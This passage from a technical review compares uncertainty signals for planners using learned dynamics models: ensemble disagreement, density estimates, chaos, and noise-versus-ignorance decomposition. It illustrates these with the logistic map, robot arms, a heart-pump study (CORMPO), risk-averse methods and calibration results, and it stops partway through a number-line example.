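Chaos needs no randomness. The logistic map, a standard example, updates a number $x$ between 0 and 1 by the rule

$$x' = r\,x(1-x)$$

Suppose the true value of $r$ is 4.00. One model has learned it exactly, and another has learned 3.99. Both start from 0.3 and then continue from their own predictions.

| Step | r = 4.00 | r = 3.99 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8379 | 0.0021 |
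| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5419 | 0.0043 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9905 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0376 | 0.0151 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.1444 | 0.0565 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.4930 | 0.1722 |
| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.9973 | 0.1257 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.0107 | 0.4369 |
| 9 | 0.9890 | 0.0423 | 0.9467 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.1617 | 0.1183 |

By step 9 the models predict nearly opposite ends of the range. The smaller gap at step 10 is a coincidence.

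At $r = 4$, small errors double at each step on average. If we write $x$ as $\sin^2\theta$, the rule becomes $x' = \sin^2(2\theta)$, so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. The error in $x$ grows unevenly. It can almost quadruple in one step near the ends of the range, as it does between steps 3 and 4, but it shrinks near the middle.

Over a long run, the map visits each value with the stationary density

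$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}}$$

This density is lowest at 0.5, where it is 0.64, compared with 1 if the visits were spread evenly. A log of a million steps would contain at least about 640 records in every interval of width 0.001, so no state is rare in absolute terms.

A planner that checks the ten-step plan would get a different verdict from each of three signals:

- **Density.** A cut-off that rejects the rarest 10% of records excludes values between 0.42 and 0.58. It stops the plan at step 2, although both models predict the next step from there almost perfectly.
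- **One-step disagreement.** Given the same $x$, the models differ by $0.01\,x(1-x)$, which never exceeds 0.0025. With a tolerance of 0.05, the planner accepts all ten steps.
- **Multi-step disagreement.** When each model continues from its own predictions, the gap passes 0.05 at step 5. The planner accepts only the first four steps.

Only the multi-step verdict depends on the system being chaotic. The density cut-off would exclude the same values for a perfectly predictable system whose records had the same distribution.

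More data extends the useful forecast slowly. Reducing the error in $r$ tenfold adds about 3.3 steps, since $2^{3.3}$ is about 10. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, those 3.3 steps require a hundred times as much data.

Multi-step disagreement can also miss chaos altogether. If every model had learned $r = 4$ exactly, they would agree at every step, because they all start from the same measured value. But an error of 0.001 in that measurement would grow as large as the whole range in about ten steps. The planner would have to run its models from several slightly different starting points to detect this.

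A planner that observes the real state after every step can replan from there, so chaos does less damage when the agent can still correct its course. It does the most damage when one early action commits the agent to an outcome many steps away.

### Contact, collisions and unstable robots

This kind of sensitivity arises when robots touch things. *ContactGuard* (2026), which checks a robot arm's next movements just before contact, is based on the observation that tiny differences around contact can determine whether an object gets nudged, slips or stays in the gripper. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys' motion isn't random in itself, but predicting where each one ends up is extremely difficult.

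A planner can shorten its forecast when the possible futures diverge. The robot-arm model in *Intercepting the Future* (2026) samples several possible futures at each step and stops when their variance exceeds the 90th percentile found in training, or after ten steps. It therefore predicts further ahead when an object moves in a straight line than after a collision. The spread between sampled futures reflects chaos, noise and missing knowledge, all of which a planner needs to account for when deciding how far ahead to predict.

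How an ensemble makes its forecast determines whether this spread appears. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained five predictors of a four-legged robot's motion and penalised the disagreement between them. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found that the released code feeds the average of the five predictions back to all of them at each step. The spread at step 100 is therefore still the disagreement between one-step predictions from the same state. In the logistic map, the same procedure would keep the gap below 0.0025 indefinitely.

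If the spread were the right size and the errors were Gaussian, 68% of real outcomes would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. Singh found that only 4.6% did at 100 steps. Letting each predictor continue from its own forecasts raised this to 33%, which is still far too low. The released version ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The test covered one robot with one gait and did not establish that its motion is chaotic, since errors can also accumulate in non-chaotic systems.

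Planning with a learned model can work even when the dynamics are unstable. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a small unicycle robot that learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional planner. During training, runs simulated with the learned model were stopped when uncertainty was high or had built up over many steps. The robot also reacts to its real state many times a second, so it never has to rely on a long, uncorrected forecast.

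### Penalties that treat noise as doubt

The noise that an ensemble's members predict and the disagreement between their means add up to the total variance:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average predicted variance} + \text{variance of the predicted means}$$

Suppose the models predict a standard deviation of 1 for a familiar jerk of the belt, and their means differ by 0.01. For an unfamiliar lift, they predict a standard deviation of 0.05, but their means differ by 0.5. The total standard deviation is 1.00 for the jerk and 0.50 for the lift. A penalty on the total is therefore twice as large for the familiar jerk, while a penalty on disagreement is fifty times as large for the unfamiliar lift.

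*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares several kinds of penalty, including this total and the predicted standard deviation that MOPO uses, both of which include noise. If the goal is a high average return, penalising well-understood noise is a mistake, because the average already accounts for it. Suppose one action earns 1.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, and another always earns 0.2. The first averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. With a penalty weight of 1, it scores −0.5, so the planner chooses the second. Over 1,000 repetitions, the first action would earn about 500, give or take 32, while the second would earn 200. More data won't correct this choice, because the noise doesn't shrink.

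### Separating noise from ignorance

The simplest way to remove the noise is to penalise only the variance of the predicted means. This misses cases where two models predict the same mean but very different variances, and so disagree about the risk. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) covers these cases by also measuring how much the predicted variances differ.

An entropy difference covers it too. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, compute the entropy of the models' combined prediction and subtract the average entropy of their separate predictions. For an ensemble of $M$ models, in the form given by *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*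 (2026), this is

$$\text{ignorance} \approx H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]$$

If two models both give left and right equal probability, each model's prediction has 1 bit of entropy and so does the combined prediction, for a difference of 0. If one model instead gives left a probability of 1 and the other gives right a probability of 1, the combined prediction still has 1 bit of entropy but the individual predictions have none, so the difference is 1 bit. A penalty on the combined entropy would be the same in both cases, even though the models disagree only in the second.

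Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy difference on a simulated river where an agent that goes over a waterfall returns to the start. The data, 7,500 random moves, was sparsest in one corner, but the estimated ignorance peaked in a different corner, beside the waterfall. The dynamics there are more complicated and a model needs more records to learn them, so density would have flagged the wrong corner. On a simpler problem, where the noise varied but the underlying curve was smooth, estimated ignorance was highest where the data was sparsest, as the density argument predicts.

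The separation is only as good as the estimate of the noise. In the walking-robot model, Singh found that training minimised the squared error of a random sample from the predicted Gaussian. The expected value of that loss is

$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted mean, $\sigma$ the predicted standard deviation and $y$ the real outcome. The loss is always lowest at $\sigma = 0$, however noisy the world is. On artificial data with known noise, the predicted noise came out 22 times too small, while training by likelihood recovered nearly the right level. Li, Krause and Hutter had taken the low values as a sign that the environment had little randomness. The robot's penalty used only disagreement between means, so this error did not enter it directly.

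*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) found that the spread predicted by a model working on compressed images did not faithfully reflect the noise. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate problem with the entropy difference. When a finite ensemble is highly confident, the noise term necessarily exceeds the ignorance term. The affected region lies below $\log(2)/N$ for $N$ members, a threshold that falls from 0.14 with five members to 0.007 with 100.

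*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) shows that ensembles whose members differ only in the randomness of training capture part of the epistemic uncertainty but miss the part that comes from which dataset was drawn. In the paper's experiments, the captured part was larger, which helps explain why such ensembles work well in practice.

Failing to separate noise from model disagreement also distorts imagined runs. Many methods pick a random ensemble member at each step, which adds the members' disagreement to the simulated noise. For example, if the steps of a random walk have a standard deviation of 1 and the members' predicted means have a standard deviation of 0.5, then after 100 steps the real position has a standard deviation of 10, but the imagined position has a standard deviation of 11.2. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Frauenknecht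 and colleagues show this overestimate in a trained ensemble and remove it by estimating the noise the members have in common. Their method assumes that the ensemble estimates the noise consistently and has negligible bias.

### CORMPO and the heart-pump patients

Tumay, Sun and colleagues avoid the separation problem by using density. Their method, CORMPO, decides when to lower the level of a pump that supports a failing heart. The levels range from 2 to 9, and the records cover 379 patients. The same change can have different results in different patients, partly because the data leaves out surgery and other medication.

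The paper objects that uncertainty penalties do not distinguish this randomness from missing knowledge, and so penalise familiar, safe actions in a noisy environment. This is a fair objection to MOPO's usual penalty. The paper also applies it to MOReL, but it is weaker there because MOReL compares the models' predictions with each other, so well-learned noise mostly cancels out.

CORMPO subtracts a multiple of $\tau - \log p(s,a)$ from the reward, where $p$ is a kernel density estimate and $\tau$ is a threshold. This lowers the reward for rare state-action pairs and raises it for common ones. Tumay and colleagues compared CORMPO with plain imitation, MOPO, MBPO (which uses a dynamics model but no penalty) and SVR, which lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data. The health reward is based on blood pressure, heart rate and pulse. The weaning score rises when the policy lowers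 the pump level while the patient is stable.

| Policy | Health reward | Abrupt changes | Weaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Imitation | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| MBPO | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
| MOPO | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
| SVR | 0.530 | 0.599 | 0.166 |
| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

CORMPO had the highest health reward and the fewest abrupt changes, but imitation's weaning score was twice as high. Health rewards varied between training runs by 0.11 to 0.15, about as much as CORMPO's lead over SVR. CORMPO's health reward fell to 0.516 when it used a different density estimator, a normalizing flow.

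A second experiment tested the argument about noise more directly. Tumay and colleagues generated artificial patient data and added random noise to 80% of the transitions. MOPO's reward fell by 10.6% and MBPO's by 4%, while CORMPO's fell by less than 0.1%. The argument predicts this pattern, but for the noisy data CORMPO used a density penalty 16 times as heavy and dropped two extra terms from its training reward. MOPO's fall of 0.11 was also no larger than its variation between runs. No baseline penalized disagreement between means, so the experiment does not show that density handles noise better than a disagreement signal properly separated from noise.

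CORMPO's guarantee assumes that model error is at most $C$ times the density penalty plus a remainder $\epsilon$. In common states the density penalty is zero, so $\epsilon$ has to cover all the error, including any caused by noise. The simulator in the proof learns by minimising squared error and uses random dropout (switching off parts of the network) to produce a spread of predictions. In the coin-toss example, such a model would predict outcomes near 0, although the real ones are −1 and +1. Its error would be close to the maximum in a state with no density penalty.

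Even a small remainder $\epsilon$ makes the guarantee nearly useless. With the paper's discount of 0.99 and health rewards between −2 and 2, returns lie between −200 and 200, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 lowers the guaranteed return by 198. The theory also requires a penalty weight of at least $198\,C$, but the program used 0.005 on the real data. That is enough only if the model's error rises by at most about 0.000025 for each unit of log density below the threshold. The results may still be useful, but the proof doesn't explain them.

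The policies are also hard to evaluate because nobody could try them on patients. Tumay and colleagues scored every policy in their learned simulator and used the same simulator to choose CORMPO's settings. When they replayed the clinicians' decisions in it, the simulated patients mostly did better than the real ones, by up to 60%. For comparison, CORMPO's lead over the clinicians is 23%. The simulator's average error was also higher when the pump level changed (7.47) than when it stayed constant (4.90). The scores are therefore more reliable for a policy that rarely makes large changes than for more active policies, whose scores could be too high or too low.

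### When the objective should include risk

Removing noise from a caution signal is right only if the average outcome is all that matters. More than the average matters to a patient, who has one course of treatment and may die even if patients do well on average. In such cases, the remedy is to change what the planner maximises.

Vlastelica and colleagues built a maze with three bridges over lava to show how noise differs from a lack of data. The middle bridge is the shortest, but random gusts can blow the agent off. Their model had enough data from every part of the maze, so the bridge was familiar and well modelled. A planner that minimised average predicted cost reached the goal 58% of the time, because its sampled futures sometimes made the crossing look safe. Adding a penalty for predicted noise raised the success rate to as much as 96%, although too large a penalty made the agent move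 very slowly.

The same paper tested a robot arm whose grip became unreliable in part of its workspace. In this test, the planner used exact copies of the noisy simulator instead of learned models, so there was no model error to detect. With the noise penalty, the arm slid a box along the table and lifted it only where its grip was reliable.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use a more general objective called conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes, here the worst tenth. Their method, 1R2R, imagines several possible next states at each step and makes the bad ones more likely during training. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_A$, the models' means have standard deviation $\sigma_E$, and everything is Gaussian, the risk-averse value of a step is

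$$V - 1.755\,|K|\,\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $V$ is the value at the average predicted state and $K$ is how much the value changes per unit of change in the next state. This combines noise and ignorance again, but it weights them by their consequences. If a parcel's loose label flutters unpredictably without affecting the delivery, $K$ is zero for that movement and so is the penalty. MOPO's usual penalty would count the flutter in full.

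In a currency-trading simulation, risk aversion raised 1R2R's score on the worst tenth of runs from 31.4 to 64.0 but lowered its average from 99.7 to 78.8. With a single model in place of the ensemble, the worst-tenth score was still 61.3, so most of the risk came from randomness in the exchange rate and very little from uncertainty about the model. MOPO scored 55.0 on the worst tenth, with wide variation between runs, and averaged 64.7. On a simulated HIV treatment task, MOPO scored zero on both measures, while 1R2R scored 53.9 on the worst tenth and 73.5 on average.

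1R2R did not score best on every task. On walker2d, with strong random pushes and data that mixed expert and mediocre runs, it scored 10.8 on the worst tenth of test runs, compared with 60.2 for a method that stays close to the recorded actions. Rigter and colleagues tuned their method and the baselines in the real environment, as Ni and colleagues did.

A designer who can still collect data has a reason to keep the terms for noise and ignorance separate. During exploration, Vlastelica and colleagues penalise noise but reward ignorance, so the agent visits unfamiliar places and learns which ones are noisy, such as a windy bridge.

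## Whether either signal can be measured reliably

A planner can only estimate the density of a state and how much its models have yet to learn. These estimates usually come from neural networks and contain errors. Researchers find the errors by testing the estimates on cases where they already know the right answer.

### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, reports the best-known failure of a density estimate. The team trained generative models, including normalizing flows, on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The models then gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than the training photographs. A planner that took high likelihood as a sign of safety would have rated the house numbers as safer than the training data.

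A simple Gaussian model shows how unfamiliar images can have a higher density than training images. Suppose each image is 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and each number varies independently around its average in the training images with a standard deviation of 1. The log density of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared deviations from those averages. That half-sum is about 1,536 for a typical training image and about 384 for greyer images with a standard deviation of 0.5. The greyer images therefore have a log density about 1,152 higher, although no training image looks like them.

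Distance between raw pixels has the same flaw. In this example, two training images are typically about 78 units apart, but a grey image is only about 62 units from a training image. An engineer can catch the grey images by rejecting images with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. The problem is also much smaller for a robot whose state is 12 joint angles and speeds. With 12 numbers instead of 3,072, the gap in log density shrinks from 1,152 to 4.5.

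### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020) that density would be an unreliable guide to what is unusual even if a generative model learned it exactly, because density changes with the coordinates used to describe the data.

Suppose the arm's parcels are cubes with sides of $s$ decimetres, where $s$ lies between 1 and 3 and has density $s/4$. The density is 0.25 for the smallest parcels and 0.75 for the largest. A second engineer logs the same parcels by volume, $V = s^3$. The change-of-variables formula gives

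$$p_V(V) = p_s(s)\left|\frac{ds}{dV}\right| = \frac{s}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{3s^2} = \frac{1}{12s}$$

Now the density is 0.083 for the smallest parcels and 0.028 for the largest. Both engineers calculated correctly from the same parcels, but a cut-off on low density would reject large parcels in this log and small parcels in the other. A third engineer could replace each side length with the share of parcels that are smaller. The density would then be 1 for every parcel, and no cut-off could separate them.

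The ratio of two densities avoids this problem because the factor $|ds/dV|$ appears in both and cancels, but the engineer then has to choose the second density. Disagreement also depends on units, since a planner has to weigh a gap in centimetres against a gap in degrees. Exact agreement between models, however, holds in every set of coordinates.

### Densities computed from features

Many engineers measure density or distance on a network's features, the internal numbers it computes from an image. This solves some of the problems with using pixels, because features can leave out overall contrast and other details that dominate a pixel-by-pixel likelihood, and there are usually fewer features than pixels. Features from the dynamics model also tend to reflect what matters for prediction.

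However, the network may discard a difference that matters. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues point to feature collapse, in which a network gives nearly the same features to inputs that are far apart. If the parcel arm's network did not encode where the gripper holds a parcel, a corner grip would have the same features as a mid-box grip, and any density computed from those features would be the same for both.

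*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated vehicle that steers around an obstacle. The training data contained no collisions, so it covered many positions near the obstacle but little variety in steering there. As a result, the model responded too weakly to steering, which made some false predictions look similar to the training data. When the team moved the steering progressively further from the recorded commands, the average nearest-neighbour distance in feature space never exceeded the cut-off. A density estimate based on a learned flow responded most, but it still accepted some dangerous commands.

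The cut-off came from a standard procedure called conformal prediction. An engineer scores held-out familiar transitions and picks a cut-off that most of them pass. With 999 transitions and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 900th smallest score. New transitions of the same kind will then pass at least 90% of the time. The procedure does not guarantee how many bad transitions it will stop.

### Errors that every model shares

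Disagreement has its own blind spot. Let $f_1, \dots, f_M$ be the predictions of an ensemble, $\bar f$ their average and $y$ the real outcome. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m - y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m - \bar f)^2$$

The average squared error of an ensemble's members equals the squared error of their mean prediction plus the variance of their predictions. Disagreement measures only the variance, so it can never exceed the average squared error, but it may be a tiny part of it. If three models predict that a parcel will stop at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 metres and it stops at 8 metres, their average squared error is about 9.007, and disagreement accounts for about 0.007 of that.

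Ensemble members often share errors because they learn from the same records with the same architecture. If that architecture is too simple, they will share an error even where data is plentiful. Suppose a parcel pushed at $v$ metres per second slides $v^2$ metres, and the log contains 10,000 pushes spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre per second. Straight-line models fitted to this log will predict a distance of about $v - 1/6$ metres. At 0.5 metres per second they predict 33 cm, while the parcel slides 25 cm. Resampling the log changes the prediction by only about 0.07 cm, so the error is more than a hundred times the disagreement. A hundred times as much data would cut the disagreement to a tenth and leave the error at 8 cm. Data density would not reveal this error either, because pushes at 0.5 metres per second are as common in the log as pushes at any other speed.

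*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), by Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, counts two kinds of error as epistemic. Estimation error comes from too little data, and approximation error comes from a mismatch between the type of model and the real system. Resampling the data reveals estimation error but not approximation error.

An engineer with labelled test data can count shared errors. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) compares classifiers two at a time and records how often both give the same wrong answer. In its worked example, five classifiers and three test cases produce 30 comparisons. Both classifiers are wrong in 19 of them, and they give the same wrong answer in 12 of those 19. For a dynamics model, the engineer would first have to decide how close two predictions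 must be to count as the same.

### Diversity, random priors and random network distillation

Mixing different types of model can expose a shared error. If one member of the sliding-parcel ensemble could represent curves, it would predict 25 cm while the others predicted 33 cm. The disagreement would not show which prediction was right. A badly designed member would also raise disagreement where the rest of the ensemble was accurate, so diversity helps only when each member is a reasonable model.

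Randomised priors keep members' predictions different where there is no data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed them in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each member's prediction is the sum of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns. Suppose the fixed network adds 3 cm to a prediction at a familiar grip and 5 cm at an unfamiliar one. The other network learns to subtract the 3 cm, but there are no records from which it could learn to subtract the 5 cm. Another member has a different fixed network, which might subtract 4 cm at the unfamiliar grip, so the two predictions would differ by 9 cm there.

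This makes it less likely that members agree by accident far from the data. However, the size of the scatter depends on the designer's choice of random network as well as on the environment. The method also does not remove errors caused by too simple a model. If both networks in each member could represent only straight lines, every member would still predict 33 cm for the sliding parcel.

Random network distillation measures novelty by how poorly a trained network copies a fixed random one, so it needs no ensemble of dynamics models. Since the fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, noise in the real outcomes cannot raise the score. But the score also doesn't reflect how hard the real dynamics are to learn. If a robot arm has logged the same pushes on a smooth belt and on one that jerks in complicated ways, the score is the same for both. The copy might also generalise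 so well that it matches the fixed network on unfamiliar state-action pairs, which would make them look familiar.

### When disagreement persists away from the data

Ensemble members could also come to agree as training continues, even where they have no data. A recent theorem gives conditions that rule this out. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must adapt to unfamiliar tasks, such as hopping on ground with more or less friction than in any recorded task.

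Let $\sigma_t(x)$ be the standard deviation of the members' predictions at a fixed input $x$ after $t$ training steps. Choose a step $t_0$, and let $\bar D$ be the total distance that the members' parameters travel after it (averaged over members as a root mean square). The theorem has two assumptions. First, moving a member's parameters by one unit changes its prediction by at most $L$. Second, the disagreement at step $t_0$ is larger than all the later movement could remove, so $\sigma_{t_0}(x) > L\bar D$. Then for every later step

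$$\sigma_t(x) \;\ge\; \sigma_{t_0}(x) - L\bar D \;>\; 0$$

The proof is that members that each move only a little cannot close a wide gap. If they differ by 10 cm at step $t_0$, $L$ is 20 cm per unit, and the parameters then move 0.3 units, the gap can shrink by at most 6 cm, so at least 4 cm remains.

The inequality does not involve the data. Jeong, Shin and colleagues argue that the second assumption fails at familiar inputs, because training acts to remove the disagreement there, but can hold at unfamiliar inputs, where training does not do this. The assumption is hard to verify because $L$ can be very large for a deep network and $\bar D$ includes movement that has not happened yet at step $t_0$.

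The team tested the theorem's conclusion instead of this assumption. Over 11 checkpoints and three training runs of the hopping task, disagreement on familiar tasks fell by a factor of 7 to 8. On unfamiliar tasks, it never dropped below 11.5 times the final level for familiar ones, and it ended 27.8 times higher. These results support using disagreement to detect unfamiliar tasks, at least in this environment. The theorem does not relate the size of the disagreement to the size of the error.

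### Early measurements against true error

In a simulator, researchers can compare a penalty with the model's real error. Lu and colleagues did this for six penalties in two tests. In the first, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured their errors on data that other controllers had collected with the same robot. In the second, they trained policies inside the models without a penalty, picked the ones whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed the imagined steps in the simulator.

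The table gives rank correlations between penalty and error, where 1 means the penalty puts all errors in the right order and 0 means no relationship. It leaves out the ensemble variance, which scored almost the same as the standard deviation.

| Penalty | Halfcheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | Halfcheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
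| Largest gap between predictions (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

MOPO's penalty did nearly as well as disagreement, even though it measures predicted noise. These simulators are deterministic, so the spread a network predicts mostly reflects its own errors. In a noisy environment, the two penalties could give different results. In the last two rows, the same models produced both the best and the worst penalties, so using an ensemble doesn't guarantee a useful signal.

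When a planner subtracts the penalty from a reward, the penalty's size matters as well as its rank correlation with the model's error. The ensemble's variance and standard deviation rank errors almost identically, but Lu and colleagues found that using the variance improved policies for the halfcheetah, while policies for the hopper never did well with it.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the penalties were higher further from the data. They took the 10% of steps with the largest errors and calculated how often such a step had a higher penalty than a step from the other 90%. With the total standard deviation as the penalty, this happened 90% of the time. When they instead took the 10% of steps furthest from the nearest record, it happened 79% of the time. The penalties tracked model error better than distance, and some steps far from the data had accurate predictions. The experiment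 doesn't show how well distance would have predicted the error.

Rare, severe errors remained hard to isolate. Penalties based on disagreement identified the worst 1% of steps with an average precision of only about 0.25, so roughly three out of four steps they flagged were false alarms, averaged over possible cut-offs.

### Two arguments against ensemble penalties

*COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) reached a more negative conclusion, finding that MOPO's penalty, which is based on predicted noise, could not accurately predict the true model error. It fitted a straight line between penalty and error on halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle, the two tasks that reward leaving the data. Lu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their tests, the ordinary correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, was only 0.41 to 0.55 for this penalty, so a line would explain about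 17% to 30% of the variation in error. COMBO's test is evidence against using predicted noise to measure error, but it did not examine disagreement between the models' average predictions.

COMBO avoids estimating uncertainty. It trains a value function that gives the long-run worth of each action, lowers the values of state-action pairs from imagined runs, and raises those of recorded pairs. In theory, this subtracts a multiple of

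$$\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{f\,d(s,a) + (1-f)\,\rho(s,a)}$$

where $\rho$ is how often the policy visits the pair in the model, $d$ is how often it appears in the data, and $f$ is the share of recorded data in training. With $f$ at 0.5, a pair that the policy visits three times as often as the data does gets a penalty of 1, and a pair missing from the data gets a penalty of 2. Changing coordinates multiplies all the densities by the same factor, which cancels. COMBO thus uses a density comparison without the coordinate problem, and training on samples spares it from estimating any density explicitly.

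COMBO averaged 5,309 on the jumping task, against 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. On a task where a robot had to close a door after learning from data about opening it, COMBO succeeded 98% of the time, MOPO 66% and MOReL 43%. The methods also differ in other ways, so these results do not prove that poor uncertainty estimates caused MOPO and MOReL to score lower.

Benechehab and colleagues questioned whether a planner needs an ensemble. Their single model predicts the next state one part at a time, using the parts already predicted as extra inputs. This helps when the parts depend on each other, as the sine and cosine of the same angle do. They used the model's predicted standard deviation as the penalty and compared it with an ensemble on the hopper.

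Calibration can be tested by recording where each real outcome falls within the predicted distribution. For a well-calibrated model, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the medium dataset, the largest departure from an even spread was 0.06 for the single model and 0.23 for the ensemble, which overestimated its errors. Policies trained with the single model scored 67.0 on that dataset, compared with 14.1 for the ensemble. On random data, the scores were about equal, at 31.3 for the single model and 32.0 for the ensemble.

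The evidence comes from only one robot and three training runs per dataset. The calibration test used held-out data from the same controllers, so it can't show whether the single model's predicted spread widens farther from the training data. MOReL's published scores are also higher than the single model's on all four datasets, although Benechehab and colleagues warn that differences in data and evaluation affect such comparisons. Their results show that a badly calibrated ensemble can perform worse than a good single model.

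### Recent comparisons on the same transitions

Studies from 2026 find that the signals overlap but are not interchangeable. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) reports that ensembles of classifiers disagree more where data is sparse. *A finite-element-inspired bipartite graph learned simulator for manufacturability assessment* (2026) trained three models of how metal sheets deform in a press and found larger errors at points where the models disagreed more. That correlation is calculated across points from all 25 test runs, so it may partly reflect regions of a sheet that are always hard to predict.

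*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested how well disagreement and distance ranked the same simulated steps by true error. The distance was related to the Mahalanobis distance and computed on features. Vakalis first studied five models that predict image features. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error when actions came from a controller trained for the task, but 0.03 when actions were random. Disagreement therefore stopped being informative in the kind of unfamiliar situation where a planner most needs a warning.

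For these five models, giving disagreement and distance equal weight improved the ranking by 0.02. Vakalis then applied the combined score, without adjustment, to two other kinds of model: TD-MPC2, which learns using rewards, and LeWorldModel, which learns to predict video without them. The table gives the rank correlations with error.

| Model | Disagreement | Distance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
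| TD-MPC2 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

Disagreement beat distance in both cases, and adding distance made the ranking slightly but reliably worse. Vakalis recommends disagreement as the default and advises engineers to retest any distance correction on each new kind of model. The result covers one task and one way of measuring distance, so it does not rule out that a better density estimate would help.

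Yu, Li and colleagues found the opposite order in their tests. They let a controller steer the simulated vehicle at random, and when a command scored above a signal's cut-off, they replaced it with the lowest-scoring alternative. Over 200 trials, the vehicle avoided a collision 91% of the time with the flow-based density, 60% with nearest-neighbour distance and 38% with disagreement. When they trained the model to respond more strongly to steering, the rates rose to 96%, 80% and 44%.

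The results probably differ partly because Vakalis ranked errors across many states and actions, while the vehicle's filter had to compare commands within a single state. All the ensemble members responded too weakly to steering, and for some commands their disagreement fell as the steering moved further from the data. The vehicle test also counted collisions instead of measuring error, and its best density estimate was a flow instead of a distance.

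Jeong, Shin and colleagues compared the signals with another outcome, how far an agent fell short of an expert on each of 30 tasks in which a four-legged robot had to run in different directions. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.55 with this shortfall, while distance from the centre of the training tasks had a correlation of −0.02. Distance from a single centre is a crude substitute for density, though, because a task can be far from the centre and still have many training tasks close by. None of these studies tested random network distillation, so they give no reason to prefer or reject it.

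A signal's measured reliability also depends on which error it is compared with. In a separate test of three LeWorldModel networks on a simulated runner, Vakalis compared the real effects of small changes in action with the effects the networks predicted. Over all features, the predicted and real changes pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. For the runner's speed, which determines the reward, the predicted effect was almost unrelated to the real one and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A signal that correctly ranked these networks by their overall feature error could still miss the errors in speed that would mislead a planner.

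## Whether checking each step separately is enough

Even a perfect signal can let an agent move into unfamiliar situations if the planner checks only one step at a time. Each check shows whether a step is familiar, but not whether the agent will have a familiar step to take afterwards. Suppose the parcel arm's log contains thousands of fast swings along the belt, but the operators always stopped recording just before the arm reached the end. Every step up to that point is common in the log, so it passes the check. But by then the arm is moving too fast to stop in time, and it will soon pass the end of the belt, where there are no records.

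### A dead end on the number line

*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that looking a few steps ahead does not solve the problem. Its example is an agent that starts at 0 and moves along the integers. Each action is a number added to the agent's position, and the reward equals the action, so the agent prefers to go right. The following log causes trouble for a planner that looks three steps ahead.

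| Position | Recorded actions | Density of each position and action |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | stay | 1/8 |
| −2 and −1 | one step left | 1/8 |
| 0 | one step left or right | 1/8 |
| 1 and 2 | one step right | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1,000 different moves, including staying | 1/8,000 |

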